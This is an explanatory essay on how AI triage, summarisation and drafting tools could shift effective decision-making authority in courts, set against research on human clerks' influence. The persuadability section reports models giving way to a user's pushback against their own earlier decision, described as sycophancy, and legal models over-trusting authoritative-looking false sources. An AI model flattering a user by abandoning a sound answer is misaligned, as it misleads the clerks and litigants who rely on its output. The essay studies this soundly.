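# AI triage and summaries in courts: does faster reading change who decides?

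## How courts screen cases and where AI enters

Most courts receive more cases than their judges can read in full, so they screen them. A first reading of each case decides whether it gets further attention and of what kind. Often office staff, court lawyers or, in many places, interns or recent law graduates do this reading, and the judge starts from what they pass on. Some courts now give part of this work to software. AI triage is the use of software to sort, label, rank or flag case files before a human reads them. The same programs can often also summarise a file or draft a ruling.

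Courts are turning to AI mainly because of workload. The National Center for State Courts' *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment* reports that half of the court professionals in a 2026 survey of US state courts described rising caseloads, more complex cases and persistent backlogs, with staff shortages worst among clerks. It is less clear how far courts have got with AI. The full report on that survey, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), describes state courts as past the question of whether to adopt AI, though the institute's parent company sells AI tools to lawyers. A consultant at the National Center was more cautious, telling Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that adoption "is real, but it's early".

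### One file from filing to decision

Suppose someone loses a claim for Social Security benefits and appeals to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. For *The Mechanics of Federal Appeals* (2011), Levy interviewed judges, clerks of court and staff attorneys in five federal appeals courts. From those interviews, we can trace how the file would have moved around 2010.

The clerk's office (called the registry in many countries) opens the file and checks that the court has the power to hear the case. Both sides then file briefs, their written arguments. The senior staff attorney, a lawyer who works for the whole court rather than for one judge, reads the briefs, recommends whether the judges should hear the lawyers in person, and rates the case's difficulty so that each panel of judges gets a fair share of hard ones. Social Security appeals usually don't get a hearing, so a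 staff attorney writes a memorandum on the case and drafts a short opinion. Three judges review these materials separately and vote in turn, without a formal meeting. Any one of them can send the case to a hearing. If none does, they vote on whether to accept the draft. Of the appeals that the First Circuit decided on their merits in 2010, about 71 percent had no hearing.

Other courts divide the labour differently. In the Third Circuit, the judges themselves decide which cases to hear in person. In the District of Columbia, a staff attorney recommends which to hear after considering the number of issues and parties, the size of the record, whether the law is new and, with particular weight, whether the person appealing has a lawyer. Staff there group ten to twenty appeals that look plainly hopeless into a single memorandum, with a brief abstract and a proposed order for each. The chief judge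 sees the memorandum first, then two colleagues do.

Many of the people who write these memos do not stay long. About half of the Third Circuit's staff attorneys were on terms of one or two years when Levy counted them, and in the Fourth Circuit 17 of 32 junior staff attorneys were on fixed terms. Trainee staff rank below them. They are interns, law students and recent graduates who work in a court under supervision, usually for a short time. Trainees have long served as first readers, the people or programs that read a file first and pass on a label, summary or memo. According to a Federal Judicial Center history of court staff, the early clerks who handled filings by people without lawyers were usually new law graduates or students, and their main job was to review every such filing.

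Judges also have their own law clerks, typically young lawyers who work in the judge's chambers. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2007) notes that no statute defines their duties. In most chambers they do legal research, draft orders and opinions, and prepare bench memos, which summarize the facts and arguments for the judge and often suggest a result.

### Screening that ends a case

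A difficulty rating only affects the order in which cases are handled or how the work is divided, so a wrong rating overloads a panel or delays a litigant. Other screening ends the case. When a supreme court that chooses its own cases declines a petition, the lower court's ruling stands, and a petition that nobody selects on first reading may not be read again.

Courts also screen requests for default judgments. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court to rule without a contest, and no opponent is there to point out defects. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in Los Angeles, where defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases. Court staff receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases each year. The court's research attorneys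 spend about four minutes on each, checking a file of some 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements, and a judge makes the decision.

When a plaintiff in a federal trial court claims a fixed sum and the defendant has not appeared, the federal rules require the clerk of court, rather than a judge, to enter judgment. *Default and Default Judgment Practices in the District Courts* (Lee and Cantone, 2024) reprints the 1935 committee debate behind the rule, in which the chair argued that it would save "five or ten minutes of the judge's time". But in 34 districts every such request goes to a judge, and in another 18 the clerk almost never enters a default judgment.

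An appeal without a hearing falls between the two kinds. Judges still decide it, but they have less material to work from, and a staff member's early view of the case helped to route it away from a hearing. Levy found that judges in all five courts could move a case back to the regular calendar. That safeguard works only if something in the memo or the briefs makes a judge want to use it.

### Four things a tool can hand over

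Early adopters among US judges told Minnesota Lawyer that they use AI for tasks from reviewing a new case to drafting the ruling. The output that the next person receives from the software differs a good deal between these stages, as an invented case can show. A company that buys old debts sues a man for $4,200, and he does not respond. He made his last payment on 3 March 2019, and the company sued on 10 June 2023. The law allows four years, so the claim is three months late and should fail.

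The simplest output is a label or a rank, such as "Undefended debt claim. No defects found. Position 212 of 340." It contains no legal reasoning, but it affects how closely staff check the file. If a court grants all its "no defects" claims in bulk, the label effectively determines the outcome. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of court AI in Brazil, China and the United States, places automatic detection of lawsuits filed too late among the low-risk uses. That seems right if a person still checks every file, flagged or not, but it is harder to accept if nobody checks the unflagged ones.

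A summary might read: "The plaintiff bought the account in 2021 and claims $4,200. The defendant has not responded." This is accurate and makes no recommendation, but it omits the date of the last payment, so a judge who reads only the summary has no reason to think about the time limit.

AI can also recommend a finding on a single legal requirement, such as "Time limit: not satisfied. Last payment 3 March 2019 (statement, page 14). Claim filed 10 June 2023." Because one serious defect is enough to defeat the request, "not satisfied" nearly decides the case, whereas "satisfied" would clear only one requirement out of a dozen.

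A draft gives the judge a complete ruling to sign, such as "The court denies the request for default judgment because the plaintiff sued after the four-year limit." But Levy heard that in the First Circuit it was not unusual for judges to rewrite a staff attorney's draft heavily or reach a different result. Only evidence can show whether judges treat a machine's draft the same way.

These four are not ranked by influence. A label can settle a case because nobody opens the file. The draft contains the most, but a judge can see that it is a decision and disagree with it.

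### How a language model produces a cited summary

Recent summaries and drafts are produced by large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text to generate plausible continuations of their input. On its own, a model answers from what it retained from training. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to a closed-book exam. Retrieval-augmented generation is more like an open-book exam, because the software first searches a set of documents for relevant passages, then gives them to the model with the question.

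The Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues built with the Los Angeles court for debt cases, is a careful example.

1. The software turns the scanned pages into text and stores each page separately, along with a string of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages whose numbers lie closest to those of a prepared query.
3. A language model copies out the quotations and tables on those pages that bear on the requirement.
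4. The software looks for each quotation in the original file and throws away any that it cannot find.
5. The model receives only the surviving passages and writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation whose citations lead back to the page.

The fourth step is a good defence against invented quotations, but it can't catch a page that the search never returned. The search rarely missed pages in the cases the team used for development, but a tool that searches many similar documents at once can do much worse. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, ran a standard search over 362 confidentiality agreements, which differ in little more than names and dates. More than 95 percent of the passages it returned came from the wrong agreement. Adding a one-sentence summary of the whole document to every passage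 before indexing reduced these errors. Debt claims are also form documents, so a court would be wise to confine the search to one case file at a time.

A model can leave out facts even when it is given the documents and doesn't have to search for them. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had twelve models summarise 100 civil rights cases from the case documents and compared the results with summaries by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 55 percent of the checklist facts that the experts had included, and about 67 percent of the facts it gave matched theirs. Models handled filing dates well and settlements badly, and scores generally fell as files grew longer. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well leave out less. Having a model go through the documents piece by piece and collect facts as it went raised coverage by 28 percentage points on average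 over the top models' summaries.

The errors that AI legal research tools make have changed. When Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools in 2024, between 17 and 33 percent of answers contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim it did not support. Those products are now outdated. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the typical error of retrieval-based tools as using a real document that is out of date or incomplete, whereas earlier models made up the document itself.

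Even a correct statement can carry a bad citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small model answer questions from five passages and cite its source. They then pasted four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. On Wikipedia-based questions, the model switched its citation to the altered passage about one time in seven, although the real source was still there. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes more generally that a citation does not prove the source shaped the sentence. A court clerk has the narrower practical question of whether page 14 gives the date, and can answer it by opening that page.

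Misplaced emphasis is harder to notice, because each statement may be accurate. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles stay closest to whichever article came first. A court file in date order opens with the plaintiff's complaint, so the same tendency would favour plaintiffs, though the finding about news may not fully apply to court files. Summaries can also change the tone of a text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models, all now old, changed the framing of an interview or product review in about 15 percent of summaries, for instance from neutral to positive.

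A missing date is harder to catch than an invented one. A reader who opens the cited page will notice the invented date, but somebody has to read the file to notice an omission, and the summary is meant to save them that reading.

### Who decides, in law and in fact

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, and in nearly all the arrangements above it belongs to a judge. Effective authority is actual influence over the outcome, which a person or tool has if the outcome would change when the input from that person or tool changed. Different people could hold the two kinds of authority long before software existed. If three judges adopt a staff attorney's draft, and would just as readily have adopted the opposite draft, the staff attorney had the effective authority in that case.

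Courts that use AI usually promise a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the software's output before it takes effect. This protects the person's formal authority, but their effective authority depends on how they review, and two psychological biases may weaken it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Worledge and colleagues point out that it does most damage when people follow a wrong recommendation in a case they would have judged correctly alone, which is called over-reliance. Anchoring is the tendency of a first number, draft or view to pull later judgments toward it. Even a judge who distrusts a draft award of $4,200 can end up closer to that figure than they would have without the draft.

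A court that runs cases through software before a judge sees them faces two questions. The first is whether reading is still faster once the time spent checking the output is counted. The second is whether a different label, summary or draft would have led to a different ruling.

A tool's accuracy score does not show how the tool affects judges' decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how its advice affects the judge's decision. Answering the third requires comparing the decision a human makes alone (D<sub>H</sub>) with the decision made with machine advice (D<sub>H+M</sub>). An excellent tool changes nothing if judges ignore it. Even when judges usually agree with a tool, that is weak evidence that the tool influenced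 them, since a judge who accepts 19 recommendations out of 20 may be deferring to it or may have received 19 good recommendations. Cases where the tool is wrong, or where an experimenter has varied its output, are better evidence of its influence.

In a real court, D<sub>H</sub> is rarely a judge alone with the whole file. In Boston the judges started from a staff attorney's memo, and in Los Angeles a research attorney spends four minutes on a case before it reaches the judge. If software takes over the first reading in such a court, it may take effective authority from the junior staff, and the judge may have had little to begin with.

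## How a sorted pile or a summary can change a decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers a theory of why people with the right to decide so often approve whatever a subordinate puts in front of them. It distinguishes that right, called formal authority, from real authority, which is roughly what the previous section called effective authority. Control tends to go to whoever has the information. The theory doesn't assume that the boss is lazy or biased, and it applies fairly well to a judge who reads only a summary.

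### Why a busy judge signs

In the model, a boss and a subordinate have several possible projects, some so bad that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing. The subordinate studies the projects and recommends one. The boss can study them too, but this takes time. If she learns what each is worth, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate recommended. If she doesn't, her best move is to approve the recommendation, as long as the two want roughly similar things, because overruling it would replace an informed choice with a guess.

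The judge in the hypothetical $4,200 debt case, whose summary left out the date of the last payment, is in the same position. The judge can't distinguish this claim from the undefended claims that deserve to succeed, and refusing some of them at random would do more harm than good, so the judge signs.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge reads one file in five in full. A first reader, human or software, makes a definite recommendation on 90 percent of files, and the judge would agree with 95 percent of those recommendations after reading the full file. Out of 1,000 cases, the judge decides 200 from the file. In 720 of the other 800, the judge signs the first reader's recommendation. In the remaining 80, nobody knows enough to decide. The judge would have decided 36 of the 720 differently after reading the file, but can't tell which 36. The first reader has effective authority over all 720,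 though, because the judge would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily.

The theory also predicts that people will check a better tool less. The boss gains (1 − αe)B from informing herself, where B is what is at stake, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, and α is the chance that an informed recommendation matches what she would have picked. With α at 0.95 and e at 0.9, reading the file is worth 14.5 percent of the stakes. If both rise to 0.99, it is worth only 2 percent, and a busy judge could reasonably spend the time elsewhere. The tool then makes fewer errors, but the judge is less likely to catch those that remain.

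Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift more control to the subordinate, and courts have most of them. An overloaded boss has less time to study each decision. Urgency shortens the investigation, and a boss who trusts the subordinate enough skips it. When several bosses share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the studying to the others. A panel of three judges reviewing one staff draft is somewhat similar, although judges have professional reasons to read that are not in the model.

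In the model, a boss's loss of control has an upside, because a subordinate who expects less interference works harder to find good projects. This may well hold for a law clerk, but a program doesn't work harder when it is checked less. A court that replaces a trainee with software therefore loses control without gaining extra effort.

A boss who hasn't studied the projects still has some power. In a variation that Aghion and Tirole describe briefly, she refuses to approve anything until the subordinate proves that the recommended project is not the harmful one. A judge can do the same by declining to sign any default judgment unless the first sheet gives the date of the last payment and the page where it appears. This works only for dangers the judge knows to ask about.

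### Ten thousand petitions

When a tool sorts the pile, the judge may never see some cases. Suppose a supreme court receives 10,000 petitions a year, of which 200 merit review. A triage tool flags 1,000 petitions, and its recall (the share of petitions meriting review that it flags) is 90 percent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit review | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Do not merit review | 820 | 8,980 | 9,800 |
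| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The tool catches 180 of the 200 petitions that deserve the flag and leaves 20 in the unflagged pile. Its precision is 18 percent, since it flags 1,000 petitions in all. The miss rate in the unflagged pile is 20 in 9,000, or about 0.22 percent. At four minutes a file, reading all 10,000 petitions takes 667 hours, while reading only the flagged ones takes 67 hours.

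So the court saves 600 hours, and 20 people who should get a review don't get one. Although the judges keep formal authority over all 10,000 petitions, the label determines the outcome for 9,000 of them.

Reading the flagged files shows the court how precise the tool is, but finding the 20 deserving petitions it missed requires reading unflagged files, which is slow because misses are rare. Suppose staff read 500 of the 9,000 unflagged files, chosen at random. Each missed petition has a 0.944 probability of being left out of the sample, so the probability that all 20 are left out is about 0.944<sup>20</sup>, or 0.32. The check would therefore find no misses about a third of the time, even though the tool misses one deserving petition in ten.

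If a court checks a random sample of the pile and finds no misses, how much that should reassure it depends on the sample size. If the true miss rate is p, a random sample of n files contains no misses with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/n. For 500 files that is 0.6 percent, or as many as 54 lost petitions in the pile of 9,000. For 3,000 files it is 0.1 percent, or about nine. (The exact limit is slightly lower, because 3,000 files are a third of the pile.) But reading 3,000 files at four minutes each takes 200 hours, a third of the time the tool saved.

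In this court, the larger check would find six or seven of the 20 misses on average, so the court would know it had a problem. The court would still have to decide whether 400 hours of net savings justify the remaining misses, but it would at least know the number when deciding. It would also need to repeat the check whenever the software or the kind of petitions coming in changed.

The calculation assumes that whoever reads the sample recognises a good petition. The readers will often be trainees, who may read a file less carefully if they know the tool didn't flag it. Mixing flagged and unflagged files without their labels would help. The court should also measure how many good petitions its staff miss when they read everything, since they may miss some even at four minutes per file. The tool's misses may not be spread evenly either. If the software reads handwriting poorly, most of the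 20 may come from prisoners who wrote their own petitions, and a separate sample of handwritten files would find them much sooner.

### How an accurate summary can slant

An accurate summary can mislead through the order of its facts, as well as by leaving something out, like the missing payment date. Suppose the debt file also contains a doubtful record of how the defendant received the lawsuit. A judge who reads about the contract and the unpaid balance first may have made up their mind before reaching that record. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* that the order of evidence and requests for an interim evaluation both affect human legal judgments, including those of judges. A triage label may work like an interim evaluation made by someone else. Language models don't reliably correct for these effects. GPT-5.2 showed them in a weaker form, and rewording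 the prompt did not consistently remove them.

Framing is the choice of words used to describe a fact. "The defendant ignored the lawsuit" and "The file contains no reply from the defendant" can both describe the same file, but the first implies that the defendant knew about the lawsuit.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested whether models slant summaries towards the person they are writing for. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. Each model summarised each decision four times, which produced 1,600 summaries. For criminal cases, the prompts asked for a summary by a judge, by a prosecutor, by a defence lawyer, and with no role. For private cases, lawyers for the two sides replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. Two other models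 then listed the facts in each decision, marked which ones helped the defence (or the plaintiff), and checked which facts each summary included.

Summaries for lawyers generally contained fewer of the facts than summaries for judges or summaries with no assigned role. Their selection of facts was only slightly slanted. In criminal cases, the defence lawyer's summaries included helpful facts at a rate 1 to 4 percentage points higher than harmful ones, depending on which model did the scoring. For the prosecutor's summaries, the gap was 0 to 2 points. Summaries with no assigned role had a gap of about 5 points, so they leaned further towards the defence than the defence lawyer's summaries did. In private cases, the two models' scores differed on which side the plaintiff's summaries favoured. The paper calls the criminal pattern strong and consistent, but these numbers are too small and too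 variable to support that.

Human readers saw a much bigger difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20 percent of its prosecutor summaries. The sample is small and the annotators agreed only moderately, but the contrast suggests that much of the slant came from emphasis and argument rather than the selection of facts. That would fit the instructions in the prompts to start with the arguments for the defence lawyer's client and to rebut the other side.

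A court would presumably ask for a judge's summary, so the prompts for lawyers don't closely match what a court would use. The study also used finished rulings, which contain only facts that the court has accepted, whereas a triage tool reads what the parties claim. The result for summaries with no role is perhaps more useful to courts, since it suggests that a summary can be unbalanced even when the prompt doesn't ask for one side's view. Cho and colleagues also worry that models will learn to infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adjust their summaries without being asked, but they did not test this.

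### Arguing a model into a verdict

The parties also influence what a tool produces, because they write most of the file. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) warn in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* that parties could manipulate an AI clerk, and that the human judge in the loop "can only do so much" about it. Even without open manipulation, a well-written brief may be enough to influence the output.

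Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much good advocacy influences a model's decision. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, so that neither answer was plainly wrong. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups, some using the same models as the advocates, then acted as judges. Each received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and had to name a winner.

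The advocates took either side at random, so each would win about half the time if skill made no difference. The stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. When the best advocate faced the worst, the figure ranged from 63 percent to over 90 percent.

Judges should respond to argument, so these numbers are not bad in themselves. Some of the effect came from legal substance. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case, it beat an otherwise identical advocate without them in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin. The judging models also seem to have responded to something other than substance, because they consistently found GPT-4o the least convincing advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. But the graduates agreed with each other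 on only 100 of 180 pairs, so any comparison with human judgment would be uncertain. Nobody has put the same arguments to real judges, so it is unclear whether the models are more persuadable than the people they would assist.

The influence of argument order is harder to defend, since order has no legal significance. Swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials. The lowest figure, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be little more than random variation, because that model also departed from its usual answer 8 to 11 percent of the time when it saw no arguments. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a larger allowance for reasoning, the swap changed 18 percent of results, compared with random variation of 3 percent.

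The 58 percent came from GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting, which had seemed the least persuadable judge. Good advocates had less effect on it mostly because it could not distinguish good arguments from bad ones. A court that tested tools only for resistance to skilled lawyers could therefore choose the model whose decisions were closest to chance.

Default judgments raise a different problem, because only the plaintiff has argued anything. In the closest test, models first decided a case without arguments and then received a single argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 7 to 19 percent of trials, while the large open models from DeepSeek and Qwen switched in 74 to 93 percent. These were hard appeals, and a missed deadline leaves less room for persuasion, but the gap still matters to a court that prefers an open model so that it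 can run the model on its own machines.

In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its decision in 55 to 66 percent of trials when the conversation included its own earlier decision followed by a user's argument against it, up from 11 to 18 percent. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 instead held to its earlier answer more firmly. A clerk who argues with a chatbot's answer and gets it to agree may therefore have learned nothing about the case.

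More capable models are not safer in every respect. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), which deals with false legal sources rather than one-sided argument, found that legal models put too much trust in such sources when they look authoritative, and that larger models did so more. All of these models will soon be out of date, but a court can run the same tests on any model it is about to buy.

In *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds*, The Irish Times reports that the researchers expect persuadable AI to give a systematic advantage to parties with better lawyers or more powerful AI advocates. In the petition example, the tool could flag polished petitions and leave clumsy ones with equally good grounds in the pile that nobody reads.

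### How to test who decides

Courts and vendors often cite the override rate, the share of cases in which the human departs from the tool's recommendation, as a sign that people remain in charge. Frequent agreement is weak evidence either way, as the previous section noted, and it can hide how often the judge gives way to the tool. Let s be the share of cases in which the judge, working alone, would have reached the tool's answer. Let J be the chance that the judge gives way in the other cases, which Raji and Liu (2025) call responsiveness in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The judge then agrees with the tool in a share s + (1 − s)J of all cases.

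An independent judge with an excellent tool might reach the same result as the tool in 95 percent of cases and never give way to it in the rest. A second judge, who would have agreed with the tool only half the time but gives way in nine out of ten of the remaining cases, also ends up agreeing with it 95 percent of the time. Both judges override the tool in 5 percent of cases, but it changes none of the first judge's decisions and 45 percent of the second's.

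A court can tell these judges apart by withholding the tool's output in randomly chosen cases and looking separately at cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose a court takes 200 requests for default judgment, and experienced lawyers who haven't seen the output work out the correct result for each. Staff decide 100 with the tool and 100 without. In each group, the tool's answer is right for 80 requests and wrong for 20.

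| | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (80 requests) | 64 | 76 |
| Tool wrong (20 requests) | 16 | 10 |
| All 100 requests | 80 | 86 |

The bottom row shows overall accuracy rising from 80 to 86 percent, but in the cases where the tool is wrong, correct decisions fall from 16 to 10. Those six added errors are over-reliance. Without the tool, staff would have reached its answer in 68 cases (64 right and 4 wrong), and with it they do so in 86. Assuming that it never pushed anyone away from its own answer, the tool changed 18 of the 32 decisions in which staff would have differed from it. A court could not learn any of this from the override rate alone, which is 14 percent.

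A summary has no override rate, because it recommends nothing that a judge could override. To test its effect, researchers have to vary the text. They could give 40 clerks the same mock debt file but include the date of the last payment in only half of the summaries. If 18 of the 20 clerks who see the date reject the claim and only three of the others do, omitting the date changed the outcome for about 15 clerks in 20. This test needs mock files because courts can't plant misleading summaries in real cases. Withholding a tool's output at random is easier to justify, especially when nobody yet knows whether the tool helps.

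### When the trial changes the judge

Even a randomised trial can mismeasure how much judges rely on a tool, because they may adjust to how often they see it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a trial gave a judge a risk score in even-numbered cases and withheld it in odd-numbered ones. The usual analysis assumes that seeing a score in one case does not affect how the judge handles the next. Raji and Liu drop this assumption and let the judge's responsiveness depend on earlier cases.

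How closely a judge follows the tool may change for several reasons. A judge who sees it more often may make it part of a routine and follow it more. One who gets too many high-risk warnings may be unable to act on them all and follow it less. A judge who notices mistakes may lose trust in it.

Routine can make judges follow a score more often as they see it in more cases. Suppose J starts at 0.2 and rises in proportion to the share of past cases that came with a score, up to 0.8 when every case has one. Suppose also that following the score in every case would raise the detention rate by 30 percentage points over the judge's own decisions. If the trial shows the score in half of each judge's cases, J settles around 0.5, and the measured effect is 0.5 × 30, or 15 points. If one judge sees the score in every case and a comparable judge never does, J is 0.8 for the first judge and the effect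 is 24 points. The case-by-case trial therefore underestimates the effect of full adoption, even when it is run correctly. With overload or loss of trust, it overestimates the effect, because judges who see the tool only half the time have less reason to tire of it.

Raji and Liu reassigned the Dane County cases to two or three simulated judges who behaved as the model assumes. When they distributed the scored cases differently among these judges, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulations show what would follow if judges behaved this way, but they don't establish that judges do. Evidence on how real people respond to overload is mixed, and some studies have found that people under pressure rely on the tool more.

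The problem probably applies to summaries as well as scores. A clerk who gets an AI summary with every other file still reads half the files without one and keeps the habit of looking for dates and signatures. That habit may fade once every file has a summary, and a pilot that alternated files would have missed the change. A trial that assigned the tool to whole chambers would detect it, but would need many chambers, because with only a few, differences between judges could easily be mistaken for an effect of the software.

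## How much clerks and trainees shaped decisions before AI

Judges relied on other people's summaries long before software could write them. The best records come from the US Supreme Court, because researchers can read the memos clerks wrote for former justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun.

### One memo for seven justices

A party who wants the Supreme Court to review a ruling files a petition for certiorari. The court receives about 8,000 of these in a typical term and grants 50 to 70, according to SCOTUSblog's *Petitions*. Since 1972, most justices have shared the first reading through the certiorari pool, which SCOTUSblog's *SCOTUStoday for Tuesday, February 10* described in 2026. One law clerk reads a petition and writes a memo for all the justices in the pool, briefly summarizing each side's arguments and recommending whether to grant review. In each chamber, another clerk goes over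 the memo for their own justice. Any justice can then list the petition for discussion, and granting review takes four votes. The court denies petitions that no justice lists without a discussion or a vote.

Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices belong to the cert pool, in which one clerk reads each petition and writes a memo for all seven. Samuel Alito, who left the pool in 2008, and Neil Gorsuch have their own clerks read every petition and advise them directly. Each petition therefore gets three separate first readings, all by clerks.

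Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg once said that she did her own homework whenever she thought a petition might deserve review. That helps a petition if the clerk's memo makes it look promising, but helps much less if the memo leaves out the petition's good point.

Memos from the U.S. Supreme Court's cert pool at first often summarised a case without recommending a result. Palmer, in *The “Bermuda Triangle?”* (2001), read the memos in Justice Powell's papers on cases that the court took, and found that 47 percent of those from the 1972 to 1974 terms made no recommendation. Clerks began recommending a result consistently in the 1981 term, and by the 1984 and 1985 terms only one memo in almost 300 lacked a recommendation. Powell's papers contain no memo explaining the change. A court that buys an AI tool only to summarise files could likewise end up using it for recommendations.

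### What 98 percent agreement can show

David Stras, then a law professor, read every pool memo from the 1984, 1985, 1991 and 1992 terms, according to ABA Journal's *Clerks Avoid Getting Their DIGs In*. He found that clerks and justices agreed on more than 98 percent of all petitions, a figure that Blake, Hacker and Hopwood (2015) cite in *Seasonal Affective Disorder*. Because the court denies nearly every petition, such high agreement doesn't by itself show that the justices deferred to clerks. At today's rates, a clerk who recommended denial every time without reading the petitions would agree with the court about 99 percent of the time.

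Supreme Court clerks recommended only about seven grants of review for every ten that the court made, Stras said in SCOTUSblog's *“Ask the Author” with David Stras*. He thinks the pool itself makes clerks cautious because they write for nearly the whole court. A clerk who recommends a grant risks embarrassment if the court later has to dismiss the case, while a recommendation to deny attracts little scrutiny.

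Palmer found that in the 1984 and 1985 terms, clerks had recommended denial in 24 percent of the cases that the U.S. Supreme Court took. Taking a case requires four votes, and only three justices were then outside the pool that shared the clerks' memos, so at least one justice in the pool must have voted against the memo's recommendation in each of those cases. Palmer concludes that the memos served mainly as summaries and not as a screen.

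That conclusion goes further than the data. Powell destroyed his records of the petitions that the court turned down, so Palmer could see which petitions justices rescued but couldn't check whether they missed others they should have rescued. A court that reads only the files its triage tool flags likewise can't tell which of the other files it should have read.

### Separating influence from agreement

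Clerks and justices may agree because they look for the same things, such as a conflict between lower courts. Black and Boyd (2012), in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, used 305 cases from Blackmun's papers to try to separate such agreement from influence. They controlled for how each justice was likely to vote anyway, then tested whether the clerk's recommendation still made a difference.

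If clerks' memos reflected only the merits of a petition, it shouldn't matter who wrote them. But it sometimes did, depending on the strength of the petition, whether the clerk recommended granting or denying it, and how close the clerk and the justice were politically. For petitions of middling strength, about 27 percent of the sample, justices were 20 percent less likely to vote with the clerk when an ideologically distant clerk recommended a grant. For strong and weak petitions, political distance made no measurable difference.

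In *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks*, Black, Boyd and Bryan (2014) studied petitions on the discussion list from the 1986 to 1993 terms. Justices followed a recommendation more often when the details in the memo supported it. They also followed recommendations to grant more often when these came from the chambers of a politically close justice. But every petition on the list had already caught some justice's attention, so the study leaves out those denied without discussion, where the memo may matter most.

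Studies that use clerks' memos to measure a petition's strength can detect the effect of a recommendation, but they tend to miss the effect of an omission. Blake and colleagues, who adapted Black and Boyd's method, count a conflict between lower courts if the clerk's memo alleges one. If a clerk overlooks a real conflict, the petition looks weak in the data, the denial looks like sound judgment, and the results don't show the clerk's influence.

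### New clerks and summer petitions

A better test would change who reads the petitions first but keep the petitions the same, and the court's calendar comes close to this. New clerks arrive in July, get a few days of training from the clerks they replace, and start on the petitions that pile up over the summer. The justices rule on these at a long conference in late September. In the 2008 to 2012 terms, they granted 0.59 percent of petitions at that conference and 1.1 percent at the others.

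To estimate how much clerks contributed to such a gap, Blake and colleagues drew 1,179 petitions from the 1987 to 1993 terms and matched summer petitions with similar ones from the rest of the year. Clerks made favourable recommendations on 7.7 percent of petitions overall, but being in the summer batch lowered this rate by 2.8 percentage points, or 36 percent. The measured strength of petitions did not vary significantly by month. At the long conference, a favourable recommendation raised a petition's chance of a grant by about 71 percentage points. From these figures, they estimated that summer petitions were about 16 percent less likely to be granted.

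The direction of this result is believable, but its size is very uncertain. One of the paper's alternative models found no significant summer effect. The reported error margin, roughly 9 to 22 percent, reflects only the number of petitions in the sample. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 2.8 alone would widen it to about 1 to 30 percent. The 71 points are based on just 15 favourable recommendations. The justices also seem to have corrected for some of the new clerks' caution, since they granted 24 of the summer petitions in the sample, at least nine of them without a favourable recommendation.

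Even so, this is the most direct evidence in these studies that a different first reader can mean a different outcome. The court's records might support a better test. Petitions go to chambers at random, and Justice Byron White's clerks recommended grants more often than those of other pool justices. If the petitions assigned to White's clerks were also granted more often, the difference would almost certainly come from the clerks.

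### Clerks' politics and justices' votes

Clerks may have less influence once the court has taken a case. Artemus Ward and David Weiden concluded this in a book on Supreme Court clerks, according to The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court*. They relied partly on former clerks, who may exaggerate their own importance. Written records also show some influence at this stage. Johnson, Stras and Black (2014) found in *Advice from the Bench (Memo)* that Justice Blackmun often asked lawyers the questions his clerks had suggested.

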